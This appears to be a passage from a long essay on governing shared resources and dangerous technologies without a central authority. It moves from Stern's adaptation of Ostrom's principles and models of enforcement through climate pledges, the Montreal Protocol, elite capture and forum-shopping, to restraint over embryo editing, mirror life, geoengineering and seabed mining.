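| Number of users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions |
| Cause of damage | People deliberately take from the resource | Damage is mostly a by-product of other activities |
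| Who bears the harm | Mostly the users | Often people in other places or later generations |
| Culture and institutions | Mostly shared | Highly varied |
| Time needed to recover | Less than a human generation | More than a generation |
| Learning from other places | Possible | Difficult |

In a village, the people who benefit from overuse also suffer from it, so they have a reason to stop. A company that burns coal may pass nearly all the climate damage to people far away. A large company can also avoid much of the damage to itself by moving to another country or line of business.

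Stern drops the first principle, clear boundaries, because almost everyone uses the atmosphere. This may be less of a problem for some dangerous technologies. If only fifty actors could build a replicator, overseers could list them, much as a village lists its members.

Stern keeps most of the other principles but rewords several. Most users cannot take part in making global rules, so he asks for meaningful participation by the range of interested and affected people. Monitors should be independent of the main users and accountable to everyone affected, because a large polluter has the best information about its own emissions and a reason to underreport them. Graduated sanctions and cheap ways to resolve disputes remain important, but the parties to a dispute may live in different countries or even different centuries.

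Rules should perhaps still fit the condition of the resource. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for at least a thousand years, so it makes more sense to limit a country's total emissions over about 40 years than to set a target for one future year, which the country could meet even after decades of heavy emissions.

Stern's biggest revision is to Ostrom's principle that higher authorities should not interfere with local groups' freedom to govern themselves. He asks those authorities to help local groups by delegating authority and providing knowledge and other resources. He also accepts that they may have to restrict local autonomy where local actors can shift the burdens of their actions onto outsiders.

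Stern adds four principles:

- Governments and other institutions should invest in science, since people need to know what to monitor.
- They should combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, because interested parties tend to interpret uncertainty in their own favour.
- They should plan to change the rules as knowledge improves.
- They should use several types of institution. An organisation with no legal power can still influence a multinational company by publicising its conduct to customers and investors.

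Stern's principles have less evidence behind them than Ostrom's originals, which she drew from many long-lasting local cases. Stern points out that there is no similar collection of successes for global commons. He adapted Ostrom's principles by reasoning, and researchers have not tested his list against dozens of cases, whereas Cox and colleagues did test hers that way.

### Why a global enforcer can decay

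Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, used a computer model to compare many local enforcement bodies with a single global one. In the model, 100 players in groups of four play a game much like the one Couto and colleagues later used to study graduated fines. A group is safe if at least three members contribute 0.1 of their starting unit. Otherwise each member loses the full unit with probability r. Defectors contribute nothing, while punishers contribute and pay an enforcement tax of 0.03.

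Enforcement also has a threshold of a quarter of the members. A local body needs one punisher in its group of four to fine every defector in the group 0.3. The global body needs 25 punishers among the 100 players to fine every defector in the population, and with fewer it fines nobody.

At each step, one randomly chosen player compares average earnings with another and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if it earns more. One time in a hundred, the player switches to a random strategy instead. Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated how often each mix of strategies would occur in the long run, and used this to work out the average share of groups that meet their target.

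| Risk of disaster after missing the target | Groups meeting it, local bodies | Groups meeting it, one global body |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

At the higher risk, players have a strong reason to contribute even without fines. When exactly two others in a group contribute, a third contribution costs 0.1 and removes an expected loss of 0.5, compared with only 0.2 at a risk of 0.2. In every other situation, a contribution still costs 0.1 but doesn't reduce the expected loss, so cooperation at low risk depends much more on enforcement.

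The global body decays once everyone cooperates, because punishers are then paying for a body that has nobody to fine. Suppose 30 players are punishers and everyone else contributes. All the groups are safe, so a contributor ends with 0.90 and a punisher with 0.87, and punishers gradually copy the contributors. Once fewer than 25 punishers remain, fines stop in every group at once. A defector in a safe group now ends with 1, so defection spreads. Fines resume only when there are 25 punishers again, and until then punishers pay the tax without any defectors being fined.

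Local enforcement weakens more gradually. If the 24 remaining punishers are spread at random, about 67% of groups contain at least one, and with ten punishers, about 35% do. Defectors in those groups lose 0.3, which can stop them from taking over. Local bodies suffer from free-riding too, but the population can settle into a mix with many contributors and just enough punishers.

The advantage of local bodies should shrink as groups grow, since a group containing the whole population would have a single global body. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that local bodies kept a significant advantage over a wide range of group sizes, although the mechanism works best in small groups.

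This is useful evidence against relying on voluntary support for one world body, such as the United Nations, the paper's example of a global institution. It is less relevant to central authority, because a government that could force everyone to pay the tax would not lose its funding when things went well, and so would not decay for this reason.

The model also assumes that disaster strikes one group at a time. If one group's failure were enough to endanger everyone, the share of groups that succeed would be the wrong measure. Suppose all 25 groups had to succeed, and their successes were independent. At a risk of 0.2, the chance of this with local bodies would be less than one in a million (0.566^25 ≈ 0.0000007). At a risk of 0.5, it would be about 54% with local bodies and 30% with the global one. The groups in the model share players, so their successes probably coincide more often than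 this calculation assumes. Even then, a success rate of 97.6% leaves many failures over a long period.

*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models groups that choose between penalties and rewards. Each group has eight members and needs six contributors. At least two members must also pay 0.03 each towards an institution, which has twice the amount they pay in. If most of these funders favour punishment, the institution takes that doubled amount from defectors. If most favour rewards, it divides the money among everyone who contributed. If the funders are tied, it uses half the money for each purpose.

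Garrido and colleagues asked how high the risk of disaster had to be before about half the groups met their target.

| Local institution | Risk needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Penalties only | 0.695 |
| Rewards only | 0.675 |
| Vote between penalties and rewards | 0.640 |

Voting did best because a population of defectors could move to cooperation through either members who rewarded cooperation or members who punished defection. The earlier *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (2021) found that, with local institutions, rewards alone beat every mix of rewards and penalties. In that model, the same players imposed both, whereas Garrido and colleagues let supporters of each form separate, competing groups.

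The 2025 comparison included no global body, and its results also suggest that local institutions may not work at low risk. In one version, nearly everyone kept defecting whenever the risk was below 0.5, even with voting. Weaker incentives may help explain this, since two funders in the 2025 model produce only 0.12 to divide among all the defectors in their group, while one punisher in the 2013 model was enough to fine each defector 0.3.

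### Ostrom's climate argument

In 2010, Ostrom argued that climate efforts at many levels were already adding up. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had promised to cut emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, and ten states in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic planned to cut carbon dioxide from their power sectors by 10% by 2018. The European Union's emissions trading scheme covered about 12,000 large industrial plants. These bodies would have to act under any global treaty, so they could start learning how to cut emissions before governments agreed on a treaty.

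Smaller units can also build trust. *The Challenge of Climate Change* points out that people who know only of a worldwide policy may fear being "suckers" who contribute while distant strangers cheat. When student residences at Oberlin College in Ohio received feedback and incentives to save energy, they cut electricity use by 32%. A utility in Sacramento sent 35,000 customers reports comparing them with their neighbours, and after six months they had reduced their energy use by only 2% more than customers who received ordinary bills.

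Ostrom acknowledged five problems with this patchwork, including leakage and inconsistent policies. A firm may not develop a cleaner technology if different rules split its market into small pieces.

The third problem was poor certification. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, projects that cut emissions in developing countries could earn credits to sell. A review of 93 randomly chosen projects found that in most cases the consultants who certified the cuts lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each project.

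Some companies also exploited the credit system. Almost 30% of the credits came from destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants. Factories could earn almost twice as much from these credits as from the refrigerants, and some appear to have started making HFC-23 mainly to be paid for destroying it.

The fifth problem was free-riding. Many governments and companies were increasing their emissions and had no policy to reduce them. Ostrom replied that some of these problems would arise under a global treaty too. Her reply is a fair defence of local action, but it does not show that local action would be enough.

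Later evaluations of pledges found mixed results. Angel Hsu and colleagues estimated in 2022 that slightly more than half of the European cities in international climate networks had probably met their 2020 targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu reported in 2025 on 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. About 61% met their targets, 9% failed, and 31% stopped mentioning them in their reports. A city can meet its target because the national grid burns less coal or because a factory has moved away, so the success rates overstate what the pledges achieved.

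National pledges have helped, but not enough. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projections of warming this century were between 3 and 3.5°C. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out their pledges in full. Global emissions still reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024. The Agreement lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States left for the second time in January 2026.

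Ostrom was right that many bodies would act without an enforceable global treaty. So far, their efforts have slowed the growth of emissions but have not brought the total down.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combines global rules with enforcement by national governments. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Every UN member state has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally aimed to eliminate.

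The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country saves $30 million a year in conversion costs by staying out, but loses $2 million a year in trade for every country that has joined. It is better off outside when the treaty has ten members, but once there are twenty it loses $40 million and does better by joining. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to join, and leaves fewer places where production can move to avoid the controls.

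The Protocol also gave poorer countries about ten more years to phase out CFCs, and richer countries have put more than $4 billion into a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs of complying. The fund supports government offices that license imports and report national data, so the global body strengthens the lower-level bodies it depends on.

Holdouts have less power to block decisions than they do under most treaties. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all members, although they usually decide by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. When a country violates the treaty, members can first offer it help, then issue a warning, and finally suspend some of its rights under the treaty, including access to trade and funding.

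The system faced a serious test over CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used atmospheric measurements to show that emissions had been rising since about 2012, which suggested illegal production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China that admitted using the chemical. In 2019, researchers using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. They could not locate the rest because many other regions had too little monitoring.

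Foreign scientists and campaigners found a violation that was missing from official reports, and China's government had the power to stop it. The government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

Ozone protection was easier than cutting greenhouse gases, partly because a small number of companies made most CFCs and could develop affordable substitutes, whereas much of the world economy runs on fossil fuels. The violations also did their damage gradually, so governments still had time to limit the harm when the increase in CFC-11 emissions was made public about six years after it began.

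## Who controls the institutions

A system with no single ruler can still depend on some members far more than others. Scientists abroad could expose the illegal production of CFC-11, for example, but only China's government could close the factories. Such members may use their position to take over the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. In elite capture, an institution's most powerful members control it or the benefits it distributes. This can happen even while the institution keeps all its rules, elections and committees.

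### Three kinds of power

*The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2019) argues that most research on polycentric systems describes the official bodies and the links between them but neglects who gets their way. It distinguishes three kinds of power, all of which appear in the European Union's Water Framework Directive, a law on the condition of rivers, lakes and groundwater.

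Power by design is the formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and distribute money. The European Parliament and Council used it to commit member states to good water quality and quantity, and to a new plan for each river basin every six years.

Pragmatic power is the discretion of the people who apply the rules. They can interpret a rule narrowly, pretend to comply or do nothing. Local officials who sided with farming interests weakened the directive's standards in individual basins and avoided applying some of its main principles in full.

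Framing power is the ability to influence how others see an issue and which parts of it they discuss. Agricultural groups portrayed the directive as interference by remote officials in Brussels. This helped keep local discussion on water quality and away from who could use how much water.

Official documents show only power by design, so two systems that look alike on paper can differ greatly in who decides. Morrison and colleagues add that having many bodies can protect against manipulation but also hide it, because outsiders may struggle to find out which body weakened a rule. They also note that power can do good, as when cities and campaign groups push others towards stronger climate policies.

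### Influence without command

People who choose what a group votes on may get the outcome they want without controlling the vote. *Is Cheap Aid Money for Participatory Development Desirable for the Poor?* (Gaspart and Platteau, 2007) describes villages where a headman or school teacher often picked the project the World Bank would finance before any meeting took place, and the other villagers heard about the choice later.

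Even the order of votes can decide the result. Suppose three states must choose one way to control a dangerous technology:

| State | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inspections | Permits | Bonds |
| B | Permits | Bonds | Inspections |
| C | Bonds | Inspections | Permits |

In pairwise votes among three states, inspections beat permits by two votes to one, permits beat bonds, and bonds beat inspections. When every state votes sincerely, the chair can decide the outcome by setting the order of the votes, without breaking any rule. A chair who wants bonds can hold the vote between inspections and permits first, then put the winner, inspections, against bonds. To get permits instead, the chair can start with bonds against inspections, then put bonds against permits.

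Giving outsiders better information does not always solve this problem. *Elite Capture Through Information Distortion* models a local elite that proposes a project to a donor with imperfect knowledge of what the villagers need. In some cases, the elite proposes a project closer to its own wishes when the donor is better informed.

Paying for monitoring is another source of influence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once,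 so the source of the auditors' pay may explain only part of the improvement.

A member can also gain influence by threatening to leave. Suppose the largest of twenty states in a treaty threatens to leave, which would cost each of the others $5 million a year. They would do better to grant it an exemption that costs them $3 million a year each. The threat is believable if the largest state would do almost as well alone, so the members that need the treaty least can demand the most.

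### Capture in community forests

When governments hand forests over to local groups, the groups' leaders may take most of the benefits. *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes* (Persha and Andersson, 2014) examines how unequally people within each community shared the forest harvest, using data from before and after decentralisation on 56 forests and 174 community groups in four countries.

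Communities made more of their own rules after decentralisation, as the reforms intended. But the risk of elite capture also rose significantly, and it was higher where more time had passed since the reform. The risk was substantially lower where an outside organisation had helped set up the local institution. These organisations may have chosen communities whose leaders were already willing to share, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference. *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India* also found less capture where outside programmes were aimed at the poor, and where independent people or groups kept challenging the elite.

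A randomised trial in Ethiopia gives stronger evidence about outside oversight. Kahsay and Bulte (2021), in *Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management*, studied forest user groups of up to 30 members, each with exclusive rights to a block of forest. The leaders tended to be richer and better educated than other members, and many were religious or clan leaders. Some worked with local brokers to sell forest products illegally.

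The trial compared three ways of improving leadership. In some groups, government officials monitored the leaders and could punish those who performed badly. In others, officials rewarded the best leaders. In the rest, members monitored the leaders and received materials, information and help to make replacing a leader easier.

Monitoring by officials who could punish leaders raised members' income and consumption and reduced inequality. Neither rewards nor monitoring by members had a detectable effect on average, although the trial could have missed smaller effects. Members had good reason to watch their leaders, since the forest provided 20 to 25% of their income. Monitoring by members did seem to work in the groups that depended most on the forest, but that comparison was not randomised.

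Ostrom's principles favour monitors who are accountable to users, and such monitors had the best record in published cases. The Ethiopian result suggests that accountability may not be enough when the person being monitored is the most powerful user. Unlike an outside official, a member who accuses a clan leader has to go on living beside him.

Close monitoring can also discourage people from becoming leaders. Kahsay and Bulte (2024), in *Monitoring and management of common property resources*, used data from 132 of these Ethiopian groups and found that monitored leaders worked harder but had less education and business experience. The post is unpaid, and monitoring leaves less room for corruption, so able people who can earn money elsewhere have less reason to become leaders. The trial included few changes of leader, so the evidence about ability comes largely from comparing groups with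 and without a monitoring committee.

Monitoring still raised members' forest income overall, perhaps because leaders spend an average of more than 40 days a year on patrol, where effort may matter more than education. A body that oversees advanced technology would depend more on expertise, so losing its most capable candidates could do more harm.

### Aid brokers and competing donors

Elections do not necessarily protect the poor from a dishonest leader. *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau, 2004) describes a village association in the West African Sahel founded by a young teacher, the son of a local chief. A European aid organisation spent two years helping the association write rules and set priorities before funding its projects. With the help of the association's accountant and two active members, the organisation then discovered falsified accounts and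 inflated invoices. It asked the association to punish the leader, but the members re-elected him and the accountant was fired.

The leader admitted keeping a significant part of the money and thought he was entitled to it. Most members agreed, because they believed they would have received nothing without him. Platteau compares their position to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Villagers who have no other way to reach a donor gain by accepting even a small share.

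A donor can improve the bargain by paying in stages. Suppose it offers $20,000 now and $80,000 later if it finds no serious fraud. A leader who keeps a quarter of each payment escapes detection and ends up with $25,000, while one who steals the whole first payment gets only $20,000. The leader might still take all of the second payment, since there is no third to lose. In Platteau's model, the villagers prevent this by insisting that their share not fall from one payment to the next.

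Competition between donors weakens this control. If a second donor would also pay $20,000 up front, the leader could steal both first payments, a total of $40,000. The original donor would then have to tolerate a leader who kept 40% of its money. In this case, several independent centres make the leader harder to discipline, because the leader can leave one for another.

Donors could share a blacklist of dishonest leaders, but Platteau doubts they would keep it up to date. An agency that reports a fraud bears the cost of finding it and admits that its own project failed, while other agencies get most of the benefit. He concludes that elite capture cannot be controlled if agencies suffer for their failures and gain only from their successes. International inspectors would face the same pressure to hide failures if governments cut inspection budgets whenever inspectors reported missing a violation.

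Larger sums can also attract people who are good at obtaining them. Platteau uses the term "development brokers" for politicians, officials and others who set up organisations to capture aid. Gaspart and Platteau report that in Cameroon, senior civil servants and politicians joined village forest committees once the committees began to control valuable forests, and made deals with companies in the towns. In one documented case, committee members embezzled half the forest fees. *New scenarios of non-violent conflict in indigenous communities* warns of a similar risk in the Colombian Amazon, where outside projects pay Indigenous communities to protect forests.

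Outside involvement therefore reduced capture in one set of cases and encouraged it in another, probably because the outsiders acted differently. Inspectors who can remove a leader give ordinary members some protection, while a donor that needs quick results and deals only with the leader makes the members more dependent on him.

### When inequality helps and when it harms

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group is more likely to obtain a public good if one member gains enough from it to pay the whole cost. In the earlier pasture example, equal limits raised each of the five herders' incomes from $400 to $720. If a guard costs $500 a season, no herder would hire one alone for a gain of $320. The limits could instead be unequal, with 24 animals for one large herder and 9 for each of the others.

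| Arrangement | Large herder earns | Each of the other four earns |
|---|---|---|
| No limits, 20 animals each | $400 | $400 |
| Limits of 24 and 9, and everyone obeys | $1,440 | $540 |
| Limits of 24 and 9, but the large herder runs 42 | $1,764 | $378 |

If everyone obeys the limits, the large herder gains $1,040 and will pay for the guard even if nobody else contributes. The others gain $140 each without paying. But a guard who depends on the large herder for wages may overlook that herder's extra animals. In that case, the large herder earns the most by grazing 42 animals, and the others earn less than they would with no limits.

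Inequality helps in this example as long as the member who pays for enforcement must also obey the rules. It becomes harmful when that member can control the guard and the others can neither replace the guard nor abandon the rules.

Real elites have acted in both ways. *Curse or Blessing?* compares two fairly similar Indian villages where the same forest reform had contrasting results, and attributes the difference largely to the role of local elites. In Nepal's Sundari community forest, local elites developed new arrangements that gave poor and marginalised people a wide range of benefits and subsidies. The Ethiopian leaders who patrolled unpaid for 40 days a year also gave their groups a great deal, though some took more than their share of the forest's income.

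Such cases cannot show which outcome is more common. One unequal village with a well-run irrigation system reveals little about unequal villages in general, according to a chapter in the book by Dietz and colleagues.

Written rules may not protect poorer members if local leaders can ignore them. In 2009 Nepal's government told community forest groups to spend 35% of their revenue on women, the poor and other marginalised people. *Experimental Evidence on Minority Participation and the Design of Community-Based Natural Resource* reports that fewer than a third of the groups had adopted such a policy by 2013. Groups that received money from foreign donors complied substantially more with the government's rules on fairness.

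The same paper describes an experiment in which people from marginalised castes and ethnic groups were more willing to join an imaginary forest group, attend its meetings and speak up if the group reserved benefits and committee seats for people like them. The experiment measured intentions, and people might be less willing to speak against a real and powerful neighbour.

Physical position can also give people power, as it does for farmers at the head of a canal. Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) studied shared groundwater schemes in which some farmers are better placed to take water than others. Audits improved compliance and made outcomes more stable. The rules changed how much farmers gained from a good position but did not remove the advantage.

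### Rules that peers cannot enforce

Peers can enforce a rule only against those they can constrain. If they punish offenders by cutting off trade, for example, the threat stops working against a state that learns to make most of what it used to import. Its weaker neighbours may still depend on trade and have to obey.

Post-AGI actors could differ in ability far more than herders or villagers do. The strongest might willingly fund monitoring of all the others, because a release by any of them would endanger it too. This would help with the weakest-link problem, but it would also protect the strongest actor's lead. The others might be unable to inspect it in return, so the system could effectively restrain every actor except the strongest.

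Morrison and colleagues suggest that more centralised forms of polycentric governance may suit new problems where people disagree about the solution and power is very unequal, and more decentralised forms familiar problems among fairly equal parties. They offer this as an idea for research and have not tested it. The idea fits the Ethiopian trial, where officials from outside the groups could discipline leaders whom ordinary members could not.

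But a central authority can be captured too, often most easily by the strongest actor, and no outside body could then correct it. Economic models do not settle whether local or central bodies are generally easier to capture. Gaspart and Platteau note that local elites can collude where higher authorities and the press are not watching. They also describe patronage networks that run from villages up to national governments, so a higher body may not be independent of the local leader it is supposed to check.

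### Appeals to other bodies

Overlapping institutions give weaker parties somewhere else to go when one body is captured. The tribes of Washington State, for example, won their share of the salmon in court. Morrison and colleagues give a less direct example from REDD+, a United Nations scheme that rewards developing countries for protecting forests. National governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders bypassed safeguards for Indigenous communities, but local organisations also used the scheme to seek more secure land rights for those communities.

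Powerful parties can use several forums too, and can usually afford more of them. In 2011 Australia banned logos on cigarette packets. Tobacco companies challenged the law in Australia's highest court. Philip Morris also moved the ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong and brought a claim under an investment treaty. Several countries, some with support from tobacco companies, complained to the World Trade Organization. Australia won every case, but the last ruling didn't come until 2020, and New Zealand delayed its own law because of the litigation.

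Each extra forum gives a party another chance to win. If a company has a 20% chance in each of three independent forums, and one victory is enough to block a rule, its overall chance is 49%. A village that can afford only one case has a 20% chance. Adding forums would help the village only if it or someone else could pay for more cases. When Philip Morris sued Uruguay over its cigarette packaging rules, Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay the government's legal costs, and Uruguay won.

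Morrison (2023) finds a related trade-off in environmental governance. More forums can bring in more participants and specialised knowledge, but can also weaken the whole system's ability to resolve conflicts and adapt to new problems. Rules on which body hears a dispute first, and whose decision is final, would limit this damage, but they would also make the body with the final say more valuable to capture.

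The tribes' victory depended on a court whose decisions bound the state too. In a dispute between states, a weak state may win a ruling that the strong one ignores. Even an enforceable ruling can come too late, as it did for the farms that hydraulic mining buried. An appeal against an irreversible act is useful only if the act is suspended until the appeal is decided. But if every appeal suspended the act it challenged, a rich actor could use appeals to delay an urgent inspection of its own laboratory.

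## Restraint on acts that one actor could take alone

No world body could suspend an attempt to edit babies' genes, create artificial organisms or cool the planet while it heard an appeal, and the body that governs the international seabed cannot bind the United States. Restraint in all four areas has depended on a mix of national laws, research funders, scientific societies, companies and public opinion. The cases therefore test restraint without a central authority, but only partly, because a single act could endanger everyone in just one of them, the creation of mirror life.

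### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. Many well-equipped fertility clinics could attempt it. The law professor Hank Greely told *China Science Daily* (2026) that setting up a suitable laboratory might cost only a few million dollars, and warned that careless attempts would probably produce sick children.

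Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it. Expert bodies were less absolute. A 2017 report by the US National Academies set out strict conditions under which trials might one day go ahead. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui later cited that report as one reason he felt free to proceed, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Why we need a 3-year moratorium on gene-edited babies* (2018).

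In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade pregnancies from edited embryos but set no criminal penalty. Several scientists abroad had known of the plan, but none managed to stop it. Greely (2019) judged the response of scientific leaders insufficient and urged them to deter such experiments and create ways to disclose plans for them.

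A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. That same year, the World Health Organization recommended a confidential channel for reporting suspected violations. Regulators could respond this way because the damage from one violation was limited. The edited children may pass the changes to their descendants, but their births did not prevent governments from stopping the next attempt.

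Nobody has publicly reported another such birth. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and no pregnancy is known to have followed.

Commercial interest has grown since then. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American start-ups that were considering embryo editing in 2025. One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. By September Origin was testing its methods on cells, as Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

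In June 2026 a team at Columbia University reported using a more precise technique than He Jiankui's to edit human embryos that it did not intend for pregnancies. *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a ‘gateway’ to ethically questionable uses* (Dattaro, 2026) quotes the team's warning that clinical use would be premature.

American companies face several obstacles at home. Every year for about a decade, Congress has used a rider on its spending bills to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer editing methods, forbids its licensees to use them on the human germline. In May 2025, three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). They repeated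 the call in November in response to the commercial efforts (ISCT, 2025, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*).

These obstacles are weaker than they look, because the rider lapses if Congress leaves it out of a single year's bill, and companies can go abroad. According to Undark, the start-up Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. At a 2025 meeting in California, the biologist Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and said that, with enough money, this could probably happen within 12 to 24 months. The three societies think the research needed to understand the risks would take much more than a decade.

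### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that one could be 10 to 30 years away.

Mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences that animals and plants have against ordinary bacteria, and might have few natural enemies. If they spread through soil and water, it might be impossible to remove them. Mirror life is therefore close to a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor.

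In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of these dangers in *Science*. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group argued that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support such work. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how scientists in other countries then took up the question. Some funders and institutes have since said they will not support attempts to create mirror organisms, and in 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

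Researchers mostly agree about the danger. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist, as saying that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But Ireland adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Individual mirror molecules are not alive and could lead to better medicines, so scientists want to continue some of the research that would also make a mirror organism easier to build. They have not yet agreed where that research should stop. A limit on precursor steps would have to specify that point, and scientists may find it harder to agree on a limit that would end some of their current projects.

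The warning came much earlier than in the genome editing case. Its signatories shared their evidence before anyone could act, which is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse. No rule forced Adamala to stop, so her decision shows that evidence alone can persuade a well-meaning researcher, but it is a poor guide to how someone intent on harm would respond.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the method researchers discuss most, aircraft would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so a single flight would change almost nothing. A government would have to keep flying for decades, which would give others time to object. Once the programme was large, however, ending it abruptly would bring on the warming it had offset, which could make the decision to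 start hard to reverse.

Opponents have stopped even very small experiments. Harvard researchers planned to test balloon equipment in Sweden in 2021. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard abandoned the whole project in 2024. That year, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt an experiment by the University of Washington and the nonprofit SilverLining on brightening clouds with sea salt. In Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), the climate scientist Katharine Ricke calls anxiety about what such experiments will lead to "very well-founded".

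In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, a small company, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without waiting for approval, and the company began selling "cooling credits". Mexico's government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments. The company continued in the United States, where in 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its releases. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but the bodies that stopped the universities had much less influence over a firm that needed neither a grant nor a host for its equipment.

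In 2025 Stardust, an Israeli-American company that hopes to sell its technology to governments, raised a larger sum, $60 million. In November 2026 researchers, advocates and funders discussed the field at a closed meeting in Iceland, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

Money on that scale would not be enough to cool the planet. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme that lowers global temperature by 1°C by the middle of the century. It would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft, which only ten states could manage. Only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition from others. One estimate of the cost, quoted in AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering*, is $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, though the entrepreneur Casey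 Handmer disputes it. A programme of that size would also be unlikely to stay secret, according to the research covered in Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?*

People disagree sharply about the danger of solar geoengineering. In September 2026 a leading scientist told a panel in New York that it had no "showstopper" risks and should be a serious option (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). Two months later, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) concluded that international law weighs against using it.

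In 2018 Simon Nicholson, Sikina Jinnah and Alexander Gillespie proposed polycentric governance of solar geoengineering that would begin with existing institutions and leave room for research. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign scholars launched in 2022, asks governments to promise not to fund the technology's development, permit outdoor experiments, grant patents on the technology or deploy it. The two proposals differ more over research than over who should hold authority. The non-use agreement would also rely on many bodies, since each country's funding agencies and patent office would have to carry it out.

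Neither proposal solves the problem of restraining the two strongest states. A ban would be fairly easy to monitor because a fleet of aircraft is hard to hide, but the other signatories might be unable to stop the United States or China. Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly see the technology as a source of strategic advantage, while governance lags behind.

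### Deep-sea mining

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the deep Pacific seabed. They grow only a few millimetres in a million years, so any that are mined will not be replaced on a human timescale. Mining also disturbs the animals living on and around them. In 2025 Daniel Jones and colleagues reported that tracks from a mining test in 1979 were still visible, although some animals had begun to return.

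Unlike the other three cases, deep-sea mining has a dedicated global regulator. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the International Seabed Authority control over mining beyond national waters and bars member states from recognising claims made outside its rules. The Authority has approved exploration but no commercial mining, because its members have not agreed on the regulations. About forty governments want a ban or a pause.

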